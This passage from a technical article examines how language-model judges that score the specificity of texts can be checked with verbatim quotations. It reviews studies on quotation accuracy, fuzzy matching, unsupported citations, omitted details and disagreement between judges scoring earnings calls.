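A match proves that the quoted characters occur in the sentence, which rules out details that the judge made up, remembered from elsewhere or corrected. According to Semin and colleagues, language models tend to "fix" text as they copy it, by repairing spelling, changing capital letters or correcting false statements. A judge reading that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 might quote the correct year, 1889, and the search would find no match.

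Everything else about an entry can still be wrong. All of these would pass the check on the Calder passage:

- "Leeds" with category 1, as if it were a person.
- "third" and "last year", which the rubric excludes.
- "£12", which leaves out the word "million".
- "about £12 million", whatever the depot really cost.
- A list containing only "Leeds", with the other five details missing.

Models often choose the wrong category when the categories are hard to tell apart. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, had six models quote and label stretches of text, including errors in generated weather reports and propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers checked 216 of the annotations by hand and found 49.5% completely correct. The models often picked out a real problem but gave it the wrong label. Dates and sums of money should be much easier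 to label than propaganda techniques, but it can still be unclear whether a name refers to an organisation or a place, as in "Leeds won on Saturday".

Code can catch some of these errors. It can require every entry under "percentage" to contain a percent sign, the words "per cent" or a fraction, and every entry under "money" to contain a currency. It can also reject phrases on a fixed list, such as "last year". Names are harder to test this way because the spelling of "Leeds" doesn't show whether it is a city or a football club.

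Missed details are the most serious gap, since there is no quotation to check. A program can still look for them by marking every digit outside the accepted quotations. In the run above, 2025 and 140 are in accepted entries but the 12 in sentence 2 isn't, so the program would flag the missing sum even if the judge had never listed it. A similar search for capital letters in the middle of sentences finds many missed names. Both searches also flag things that don't count, such as page numbers, so their results should go to a person or back to the judge instead of straight into the score.

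### Positions, tags or quotations

There are three common ways for a model to identify a span, which is a continuous stretch of characters in a text. The model can quote the span, give the positions of its first and last characters, or copy out the whole text with a marker before and after each span.

Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, needed models to mark the exact words in Czech and Slovak documents that support or contradict a claim. In slides on the work, Jarolím and colleagues illustrate three formats for this (positions in the text, a tagged copy of the text, and a quotation) with the claim that a Call of Duty game was successful. The supporting words say that it was the fastest in the series to reach "1 billion dollars in revenue". The positions given, 42 to 118, start at the word "from" in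 an earlier sentence and stop before the sales figure. The tagged copy marks the right words but repeats the entire text. The quotation is short and nearly right, but it has "dollar" where the text has "dollars", so a verbatim check would reject it.

Character positions are unreliable because language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and learn only indirectly how many characters each token contains. In the Calder passage, "Leeds" occupies characters 48 to 52, so a judge that answered 47 to 51 would mark a space and "Leed".

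A wrong position is also harder to notice than a wrong quotation. Any start and end positions within the text select some real characters, so a program can't detect that they are the wrong ones. A wrong quotation usually matches nothing in the text, so the program can reject it. This is a strong reason to prefer quotations for an auditable score, even if a judge could count characters fairly well.

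Tagging shows which occurrence of a repeated word the judge means, but it takes much more output. Quoting 40 details from an earnings call might take 80 or 100 words, whereas tagging them would mean copying out all 3,900 words of the call. Kasner and colleagues also note that tagging has no fallback if the judge miscopies the text, while a failed quotation doesn't affect the others. They chose quotations for this reason, and in preliminary tests models usually copied short passages correctly. But Jarolím and colleagues found that models often miscopied passages from their Czech and Slovak documents.

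Semin and colleagues compared the formats on four tasks. The task closest to specificity scoring was finding the names of people, organisations and places in 7,523 examples across 13 languages. Tagging was the most robust format across the four tasks, but quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens. Tagging is therefore a reasonable choice for short texts that often repeat the same words, and quoting suits most other texts.

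A quotation can be ambiguous because the same string can occur several times, a problem that tags avoid. Some researchers ask the model to add which occurrence it is quoting, such as the second "Leeds", but this again relies on the model's ability to count. Sentence numbers are easier for a judge because it only has to copy a number already in the text. Sentence numbers fail only when a string occurs twice in one sentence, which rarely affects a count of details.

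Semin and colleagues also built LogitMatch, a method that makes inexact quotation impossible. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of candidates. LogitMatch restricts the candidates only while the model is writing a quotation. The first token must occur in the input text, and after each token the model must either continue with whatever comes next in the text or end the quotation. A judge that had written "£12" could not add "m", and would have to continue towards "million" or stop.

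Under LogitMatch every quotation matches, so the match rate doesn't measure how carefully the judge worked. A quotation cut short to "£12" would still pass. The method also needs control over how the model chooses its tokens, which in practice means running the model on one's own computers.

### RULERS: a locked rubric and checked evidence

Hong and colleagues ran the most complete test of quotation in a scoring system with RULERS, which they first posted in January 2026. RULERS scores essays and other texts for quality, which is harder than counting details. It first sets a fixed rubric, then makes the judge apply it with quoted evidence, and finally adjusts the scores to match those of human graders.

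In the first stage, a language model turns a written rubric into a structured file. For the essays, the file has four traits (position, evidence, organisation and language), 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels, and rules for the evidence each item needs. The system computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. The judge uses the same file for every text in the task.

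Locking matters because the conversion gives different results each time. Hong and colleagues repeated it three times for each dataset. Each run produced 20 items and kept the intended traits, but the kinds of evidence the items required varied widely. For a rubric on summaries, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Without a locked file, a judge could score two summaries against quite different items. A specificity rubric written by hand doesn't need converting, but storing its hash with every score is an easy way to show that two scores came from the same rubric.

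In the second stage, the judge receives the text as numbered sentences and paragraphs and marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The evidence it has to give depends on the type of item:

| Type of item | Used for | What the judge returns | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | A claim, an example, a spelling error | A quotation from one sentence | The quotation occurs in that sentence |
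| Span level | Coherence, development of an argument | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation | The passage occurs in that paragraph |
| Global diagnostic | Tone, overall flow | A short statement about the whole text, with supporting passages | The passages occur where the judge places them |
| Weakly groundable | Subjective qualities that no short quotation can justify | A decision with lower confidence, or a request for human review | No quotation to check; the item adds to the recorded uncertainty |

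The prompt requires the judge to supply a fixed number of quotations for each trait (two in the essay example), each of which must be "a verbatim substring of the specified sentence text". Nearly all the evidence for a specificity rubric would be local quotes, which are the easiest type to check.

The program adds up the marks for each trait, divides by the highest possible total and converts the result to the trait's scale. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.

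Hong and colleagues illustrate the process with a student's essay urging people to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that shipped help overseas after the Second World War. For the item on grammar and spelling, the judge gives a mark of 1 and quotes "oppurtunity of a lifetime". If the judge had corrected the spelling, the quotation would have failed the check and no longer shown the error.

The program reports eight pieces of evidence for this essay, all valid. One belongs to a weakly groundable item on readability and contains no quotation, so seven is the more meaningful total. Another is for the item on whether the essay puts its reasons in a coherent order. The judge quotes a sentence saying there are "a few different reasons", which matches the essay but is almost no evidence about their order.

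The third stage, calibration, corrects for judges that are stricter or more lenient than people. It uses 200 texts that people have scored. A regression combines the trait scores with other signals, including the judge's confidence and the length of the text, into one provisional score. The system then converts this to a human score by rank, so a text with a higher provisional score than 70% of the 200 texts gets the human score at the 70th percentile. The example essay had trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and its final score was 4, the same as the human grade.

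Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge, RULERS reached 0.708 on 7,421 school essays, and the best of four rival methods reached 0.557.

Those rivals had no calibration stage. When the researchers calibrated a judge that gave each essay one overall score, its agreement was 0.541, so calibration alone doesn't explain the advantage of RULERS on essays. On summaries, RULERS scored 0.398, only slightly above the 0.389 of a calibrated rival that used a checklist without checked quotations.

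To find out what each stage contributes, they removed one stage at a time and kept as much of the rest as possible. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much each result would vary across different samples of texts.

| Version | School essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |
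| Without the locked rubric | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.548 ± 0.041 |
| Without quoted evidence | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |
| Without matching to human scores | 0.657 ± 0.060 | 0.340 ± 0.021 | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.504 ± 0.019 |

Removing quoted evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, but by less than removing either of the other stages. The drops on school essays and summaries were about 0.025, smaller than or similar to the standard errors of the reduced versions. The consistent direction suggests a small benefit, though no single dataset establishes one. The experiment removed the quotations and the check on them together, so it can't show which of the two helped.

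The main reason to ask for quotations is therefore to let people audit the score, though accuracy may also improve. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per school essay to produce auditable scores, compared with 1,400 for a judge that gave only an overall score. A specificity judge should need fewer than RULERS because it doesn't write summaries or justifications.

The experiment used models from 2024, and current judges may copy text and grade more accurately. The result may also understate the value of quotations for judging specificity, because in essay grading a quotation only illustrates a judgement about quality. A program that scores specificity by counting details counts the quotations themselves, so every false or duplicate entry changes the score directly.

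### Quoting a source

The same search can check quotations from a source, but here the judge has to find the passage that bears on a claim and decide whether it supports the claim. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this while looking for unsupported statements in summaries, answers and articles that other models had written from given documents.

In their example, an article describes a restaurant as offering takeaway food and catering, but the source data list takeaway and not catering. A model that reasons without quoting marks both services as consistent with the data. If it has to quote the relevant entry for each service, it finds nothing about catering and marks those words as unsupported.

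Huang and colleagues started by observing that when earlier models completely failed to find the right spans, their reasoning was more likely to contain no quotation from the source. The difference from other cases was around 20 percentage points on all three kinds of text. This is only a correlation, and difficult cases might cause both the failures and the missing quotations.

They then trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. At each step of its reasoning, the model had to say what it was checking, quote the shortest passage that settled the matter, and explain what the passage showed. Its reward was

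accuracy in marking unsupported spans − quotation penalty.

The penalty was 0.5 if any step lacked a quotation. Otherwise, it was the share of each quotation that fell outside its longest unbroken match with the source, averaged across quotations. If the source says "about £12 million" and the model quotes "£12m", the longest match is "£12", three of the four characters, so the penalty is 0.25. Quoting "£13 million" gives a penalty of about 0.27, because the longest match is " million", eight of the eleven characters including the space. The penalty therefore barely distinguishes a harmless abbreviation from a wrong figure. That is tolerable in training, where the aim is to push the model towards copying, but a final check needs an exact match.

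Huang and colleagues report accuracy as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. A model with seven billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) scored 57.5 out of 100 with this training, compared with 54.4 for similar training without quotations. When the researchers kept the instruction to quote but removed the penalty, the model scored 54.9, losing most of the gain.

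The quotations changed even more. Nearly 100% of the quoted text matched the source with the penalty, but between 50% and 60% matched without it, as the model began to paraphrase. A judge's quotations may therefore include paraphrases that go unnoticed if no one checks them against the source.

Prompting without training helped less. Telling OpenAI's models to quote at every step raised GPT-5's F1 from 42.2 to 43.2 and o3's from 51.2 to 52.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gained more, from 33.7 to 38.2. These gains fit the small effect in RULERS. An instruction to quote makes a judgement easier to check and sometimes slightly better.

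A quotation can match its source exactly and still be irrelevant to the claim it accompanies. Huang and colleagues used a language model to grade relevance, and it rated about 96% of the trained model's quotations relevant to their claims. The other 4% or so could still pass a verbatim check. A quotation also can't show that something is missing from a source. If the judge reports that the restaurant data never mention catering, a program can confirm that the quoted entry exists, but someone still has to search the rest.

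Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, built judges that return a rating, an explanation and verbatim citations from the text's source material. A language model wrote many of the training examples, and the researchers discarded those whose citations didn't occur word for word in the source material, so that the judges would learn from exact quotations.

The judges evaluated summaries of 50 customer-support conversations. Experts in machine learning then marked each rating right or wrong and chose their own citations for the claims in the judges' explanations. The largest REC judge rated completeness correctly 96% of the time, but its citations had an F1 of only 0.67 against the experts' choices. The gap was widest for Mistral-7B, a small open model without the special training. It was right every time it rated whether a summary followed instructions, but its citations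 had an F1 of 0.05.

The citation test accepted only passages that both experts had chosen, so a judge could lose marks for citing a reasonable alternative. Hsu and colleagues also found that their own judges tended to cite a few too many sentences. But a score of 0.05 is too low to be explained by reasonable differences over which passages to cite. A judge can give the right rating and cite the wrong evidence, so its citations need checking even if its ratings have been accurate.

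## How quotation fails as a check

A quotation may not match the text because the model changed the formatting, left words out, paraphrased, joined separate sentences or made something up. An exact quotation is still useless as evidence if it doesn't support the claim beside it or if the surrounding words reverse its meaning. A list of exact quotations can also leave out half the details in the text.

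Most of the measurements come from models that answered questions and quoted sources to support their answers, not from judges listing the details in a text. Both tasks involve copying words exactly, but an answering model also has to choose a passage that supports its answer.

### Quotations that don't match

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 67 veterinary questions. For each question, the models received up to ten research articles and had to back every claim with one or more excerpts. The 402 answers contained about 12,650 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. A program searched for each excerpt in its article. Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified those the program couldn't find as formatting differences, faithful paraphrases or fabrications.

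| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Match anywhere in the source, allowing ellipses | Only formatting differs | Paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 94.9% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 93.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
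| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 55.5% | 6.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

The last four columns add up to 100%. They show that a low rate of exact matches needn't mean that a model invents quotations. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and allowing for that closes most of its gap with Gemini. But more than a third of Mistral Small 4's excerpts were paraphrases or fabrications. Of 100 excerpts that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini sorted 89 into the right category and missed three of the 19 fabrications.

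These percentages don't transfer directly to a judge. A judge might quote only "140 people", which has 10 characters instead of 128, so there is less to get wrong and no reason to use an ellipsis. The task and the prompt also affect the rate. GPT-5.4 copied 80.2% of its veterinary excerpts exactly. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it answered clinical questions with short quotations from medical guidelines and copied 94.3% of them exactly. In the same test, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the verbatim check, while 31% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. The gap between large and small models probably carries over to judging, so a project that uses cheap judges to save money needs the check more.

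Extraction, in which a model only has to pull passages out of a document, is closer to a specificity judge's job, but models can still miscopy the text. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash occasionally altered special characters and uncommon legal terms while extracting statements of fact from criminal-court opinions. The researchers added a step to align its output with the original text.

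*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) gives an example of stitching, also from extraction. GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a passage from a speech in the US Congress about police officers who died after the attack on the Capitol. It returned three real sentences but skipped two between the second and the third. The third begins "That is not happening". In the speech, "that" refers to a small gesture such as a plaque, but in GPT-5's version it refers to the families' wish for recognition. A search for GPT-5's whole answer would fail, but a sentence-by-sentence search would accept all three sentences.

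This is a single case, and GPT-5 completed the task more than 90% of the time. A judge that returns each detail as a separate entry with a sentence number has little opportunity to stitch pieces of text together. The risk is greater when a rubric asks for longer passages as evidence.

### Exact or fuzzy matching

A character-by-character search rejects some accurate quotations. If a text reads "Calder Freight’s Leeds depot cost about £12 million" with a curly apostrophe, and the judge copies it with a straight one, the search finds no match even though every word is right. Fuzzy matching avoids this by accepting any quotation that is similar enough to the text.

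Similarity doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed. In the 51-character quotation, a wrong apostrophe leaves 50 characters matching, a similarity of 98%. Writing "£13 million" instead of "£12 million" also changes one character, so the similarity is the same and no threshold can accept the first error and reject the second. Longer quotations make this worse, since a single wrong digit in a 128-character excerpt leaves a similarity above 99%.

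Comparing words instead of characters doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong figure can still score higher than a harmless abbreviation. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two passages share by the number of different words in the two together. The Calder sentence "It cost about £12 million and employs 140 people" has nine words. A quotation that changes the figure to "£13 million" shares eight words out of ten, so it scores 0.8. One that abbreviates the figure to "£12m" shares seven out of ten and scores 0.7.

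In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer questions from documents and follow each claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim snippet. If a snippet was not exact but was close enough to the source to meet a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, the program replaced it with the most similar passage. On a set of general-knowledge questions, this raised the F1 score for agreement between Qwen3-8B's snippets and the reference evidence from 12.80 to 61.87 out of 100.

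Repair probably doesn't explain the whole gain. It changes only the snippet, but the F1 for choosing the right document also rose, from 33.87 to 80.98. The version with repair also let the model retry badly formed citations, and it produced more citations. On biomedical questions, the snippet score of the other model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 28.84 to 20.90.

Whether a repair does harm depends on what the quotation is for. If a judge is listing details and miscopies the text's "£12 million" as "£13 million", restoring the original words gives the right count, because the text does contain a sum of money. But if the quotation is evidence for a claim that the depot cost £13 million, a program that restores the words and records a match will make a false claim look supported.

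Numbers need exact matching because a wrong number still looks plausible. A reader who sees "employes 140 people" knows that the writer meant "employs", but can't tell from "£13 million" that the source said "£12 million". Small changes can also turn one name into another, as with Austria and Australia, or reverse a statement by dropping a "not". Fuzzy matching is therefore of little use for checking a list of details, because almost every entry is a name or a number.

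Normalising is a better way to rescue genuine quotations, including the one with the wrong apostrophe, as long as it removes only differences that can't change the meaning. Besides quotation marks and spaces, Zhang and colleagues normalise dashes and capital letters. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Judgments to Issues*. To check legal references that a model extracted from Italian tax judgments, they delete every space and every character that isn't a letter or a digit. This suits legal references, which vary in punctuation, but it would be a mistake for sums and percentages, because "2.5%" and "25%" would both become "25".

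Zhang and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments occur in the source in the right order. They ignore fragments of fewer than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remain. In the Calder passage, this rule would accept "opened a depot in Leeds … £13m … employs 140 people", because the invented sum is too short to be checked. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal citations, is stricter. It allows an ellipsis only to leave text out, and it counts the whole sentence as a hallucination if any visible word isn't verbatim. A judge that lists details never needs an ellipsis, so the program can reject any quotation in which the judge has added one.

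Where a project does want to rescue near matches, it can use fuzzy matching to find the passage and exact matching to decide:

1. Normalise the text and the quotation, then search for an exact match.
2. If there isn't one, use a fuzzy search to find the closest stretch of text.
3. Compare the numbers, currencies, units, names and negatives in the two versions, and reject the quotation if any of them differ.
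4. If only other words differ, replace the judge's wording with the text's and record the repair.

McCammon divided the work in a similar way when matching quotations to speech transcripts. A fuzzy search picked out a short stretch of the transcript, and a language model then located the quotation within it. Compared with giving the model the whole transcript, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points and cut the average cost of a correct answer from 5.5 cents to about half a cent. Matching against speech transcripts has to allow for differences in wording because a transcript may have "Rule 20" where the official record has "Rule XX". Such differences are harder to justify in a specificity judge's quotations, since the judge reads the same text that the program searches.

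### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

Zhang and colleagues measured how often an exact quotation also fully supports the claim it accompanies. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease, and had to follow each claim with a short verbatim quotation. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged every claim that had at least one matching quotation. Given the question, the claim and the quotations, it decided whether the quotations supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. On a sample of 70 claims, it agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with another 89% of the time.

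The strict support rate is the share of these claims with full support, and the lenient rate adds those with partial support. Across the 14 models, the strict rate ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%, and the lenient rate from 83.1% to 100%. The two rates were far apart for Claude Opus 5. All its quotations were verbatim and nearly all were relevant, but only 37.8% of the claims had full support.

| Model | Strict, claims under 25 words | Strict, 25 to 34 words | Strict, 35 words or more | Strict, all claims | Lenient, all claims |
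|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.9% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 76.4% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 73.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.3% | 42.6% | 28.1% | 37.8% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.9% | 35.5% | 24.7% | 33.8% | 99.4% |

Longer claims usually have less support because the quotation has more to cover, and Claude Opus 5 writes many long claims. But even if its claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, its strict rate would be only about 45%, so length accounts for about 7 of the 39 percentage points between the two models. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, both rates were lower, at 29.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 64.1% for GPT-5.4, but most of the gap remained.

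In most of the shortfalls, the claim included a detail that was missing from the quotation. Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins, but its quotation named the drugs without any doses. A specificity score counts details like these, so an answer can earn credit for details that its quotations don't support. Less often, the claim strengthened a recommendation, extended it to more patients or presented an association as a cause.

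The failures were partly due to the original prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes", the strict rate rose for every model, by 11.3 points on average, and quotations became about a quarter longer. A rubric that asks a judge for evidence should use the second wording.

Yeginbergen and colleagues found a related problem in small models, which often cited the right document but quoted the wrong part of it. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, Qwen3-8B with prompting alone had an F1 of 56.42 for citing documents and 5.56 for quoting snippets. The snippet score compares each quotation with reference evidence, so a good alternative passage could lose marks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

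A count of details largely avoids this kind of failure, because the quotation is itself the detail and doesn't have to support a separate claim. With a checklist, though, a judge might mark the item "States the month or year of opening" as present and quote "opened a depot in Leeds", which appears in the Calder passage but contains no date. A program can catch this by requiring a date in the quotation for every item about dates, and a sum of money for every item about cost. For items without such an obvious marker, a second judge can be shown only the item and the quotation and decide whether the quotation satisfies the item.

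However, a judge that sees only the quotation can miss context that reverses its meaning. Suppose a text says "Calder Freight denied that the depot had cost £12 million". The words "the depot had cost £12 million" are an exact quotation, but on their own they state as fact what the company denied. Zhang and colleagues' judge couldn't have detected such an omission because it wasn't given the surrounding section, so the true support rates may be lower than the reported ones. When a quotation is used as evidence that a claim is true, the judge should also be given the whole sentence and the sentences around it. The denial doesn't affect a specificity count, because the sum is a detail either way.

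People may not catch these failures by reading the answers. Kartáč and colleagues point to earlier research in which citations made readers less critical of an answer, whether or not the citations were correct.

### Details the judge never quoted

A verbatim check tests only the details the judge lists, so a judge that copies five of a text's ten details perfectly and misses the other five still has a match rate of 100%. Kasner and colleagues warn that marking spans is poorly suited to finding omissions.

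Piccioli and colleagues measured omissions in a task much like listing details. DeepSeek V3 extracted the legal issues from Italian tax judgments, and two tax-law experts independently listed the issues in 20 of those judgments before seeing its output. Each expert accepted 28 of the model's 30 issues, a precision of 93.3%. But one expert had listed 47 issues and the other 37, so the model's recall was only about 60% against the first list and 76% against the second.

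The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the main issues, "typically one or two". A specificity rubric should ask for every detail without suggesting how many to expect. The researchers also noticed that the model tended towards a certain length of output and left issues out when a judgment needed a longer one, so they had it list the issues first and then fill in the particulars of each one separately. Splitting a 3,900-word earnings call into sections of a few hundred words is a sensible precaution for a model judge.

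Omissions may also cluster towards the end of a text. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five documents, compared with 40% under an even spread. McCammon's models located 88.1% of the passages in the first third of a transcript and 79.2% in the last third. The gap was only about two points in a separate test on ten transcripts, so the effect isn't universal. A program can check for it by counting the unquoted digits and capitalised names in each part of the text. If these are concentrated near the end, the judge has probably missed something there.

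The simplest way to find omissions is to give the judge the text and the list of details already accepted, and ask only for details that aren't on the list. The new quotations then go through the same verbatim check. Zhang and colleagues used a second pass to look for missing evidence. For 345 claims by Claude Opus 5 whose quotations had left something out, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the guideline sections again and found a matching passage for 316. Counting those as supported raised the supported share of all Claude Opus 5's claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

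The same judge may overlook the same details twice, so a different model is a better choice for the second pass. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many details both judges missed. Suppose one judge finds 40 details and another finds 36, with 32 in common. The first judge found 32 of the second's 36, or 89%. If it found 89% of all the details, the total is 40 ÷ 0.89, or 45. The two lists together contain 44, so about one detail is missing from both. This assumes that the judges miss details independently. If both tend to miss the same difficult details, the true total is higher.

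**A named-entity tagger**, the kind of program that computes the entity ratio, can also produce a list to compare with the judge's. It works differently from the judge, so any name, date or sum that only the tagger finds is a possible omission. Piccioli and colleagues used a specialised parser to find every legal reference in a judgment, and removed any that the model had made up. Comparing the parser's list with the model's would also show which references the model had missed. A tagger will still miss anything outside its fixed categories.

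People annotating a sample of the texts can find details that both the judge and the tagger miss. They should make their own lists before seeing the judge's, as the tax-law experts did, because the judge's list could influence what they look for. Their lists won't be perfect either. When Kasner and colleagues reviewed 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, they found only 45.3% completely correct, about the same as for the models. Dates and names are easier to mark, but two people should still annotate some of the same texts.

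Comparing the lists requires a rule for partial matches. If the annotator marks "£12 million" and the judge quotes "about £12 million", an exact comparison counts one missed detail and one false one, although both found the same sum. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) avoids this by comparing the words that each list covers instead of whole spans. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) calculates recall twice, once with exact matches and once accepting any span of the same category that overlaps by at least half. Under the looser rule, "about £12 million" matches "£12 million" because they share two words out of three. "£12", which is a different sum, shares only one word out of three with "about £12 million" and does not match. Any rise in recall under the looser rule mostly reflects disagreement about where a detail starts and ends, and the details that still have no match are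 the likely omissions.

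## How far different judges agree on the same text

A verbatim check shows that the details a judge lists are in the text, but a second judge with the same text and rubric may list different ones. If scores depend heavily on the judge, two companies' scores may differ only because different models scored them.

Boustanifar and Mansouri measured this dependence in their study of 1,946 earnings calls, which companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held in 2024. Their seven judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small, DeepSeek's chat model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Every judge scored every call with identical prompts, no tools and a temperature of 0. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at 0 it takes the likeliest one.)

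The ratio from the counting prompt had the weakest agreement between judges of all thirteen measures in the study. The prompt should have produced closer agreement than the holistic one, because its closed list of categories and rule for the arithmetic leave little to opinion. The table gives rank correlations between pairs of judges.

| Measure | Lowest pair | Mean of all pairs | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
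| Sentiment | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Specificity, holistic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Integrity | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Specificity ratio, counted | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Average of 13 measures | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The two judges that agreed most on the ratio still agreed less than an average pair did on the holistic score. The judges also ranked calls more consistently by how much managers stressed integrity, which is a far vaguer idea than the number of dates and names.

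### Where the counted ratio went wrong

The judges disagreed about how many details the calls contained. The median count per call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. A rule-based program that the researchers ran on the same calls found about 1.3 specific items per hundred words, or about 50 in a call of average length. The judges agreed to some extent about which calls contained more details, with a mean rank correlation of 0.43 between their counts.

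The prompt may have made the counts worse by asking judges for the number of items before they had listed any. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through long passages and asked models to count them. When the models answered immediately, median accuracy across 12 groups of open models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty, even in passages of only about a thousand tokens. When the models could reason first, they listed the records one by one, and average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

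Listing items first still doesn't guarantee a correct total. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of one as

(1 − γ)^N,

where N is the number of records and γ is the chance of failing on any one of them. A judge with a 2% chance of missing each detail has only a 45% chance of listing all 40 details in a call.

Different models also miscount in different ways. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same bracketed lists to count. Qwen models and the larger Gemma model often changed an odd length to a nearby even number, Llama tended to count too few items, and OLMo's wrong answers clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Two judges could therefore find the same details and still report different totals.

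The judges did much worse on the second number in the ratio, the length of the text. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models gave the lowest word counts, about a tenth of the true figure, and OpenAI's gave the highest. According to its responses, DeepSeek's model estimated the count by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. That rule overestimates the number of words in ordinary English, so the model's character count was presumably also far too low.

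Judges struggle with word totals, as they do with character positions, because they read tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok, so even an exact token count wouldn't convert to words at a fixed rate. Long counts are also difficult in themselves. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. The median model stopped counting reliably at 50 items and the best at 627, and many wrong answers were round numbers. These limits don't transfer exactly to transcripts, whose words aren't identical, but an average call has 3,900 words.

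A wrong word count changes the score even if the judge finds every detail. The Calder Freight passage has five clear details in 29 words, a ratio of 0.17. If a judge finds the same five details but reports 58 words, the ratio falls to 0.09. If it reports three words, the ratio rises to 1.7, above the scale's maximum of 1.

The judges' errors varied from call to call, which can change the ranking where a constant error would not. Their word totals had a mean rank correlation of only 0.12, so the judges barely agreed on which calls were longer. For example, a call with 30 details in 2,000 words is denser than one with 40 details in 4,000 words, at 1.5 details per hundred words against 1.0. A judge that guesses 2,500 words for both gets 1.2 for the first and 1.6 for the second, which reverses the order.

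Boustanifar and Mansouri tested how much of the disagreement came from the judges' guesses at text length by dividing each judge's count by the true number of words. Mean agreement on the ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The remaining disagreement is still large and comes from the counts. Even with the right lengths, these models, given this prompt, agreed slightly less on the counted ratio than on the holistic score.

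The lists also made Llama's answers hit the output length limit for 68 calls, so those calls have no usable ratio from that judge. A program should check that each answer is complete before scoring it, because an incomplete list can make a text seem to have few details.

### What newer models have improved

Several of the seven judges were cheap models that were already old by the time of the study. To see whether newer models had less of the problem, the researchers rescored a random sample of 250 calls using the same prompts and two models current in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

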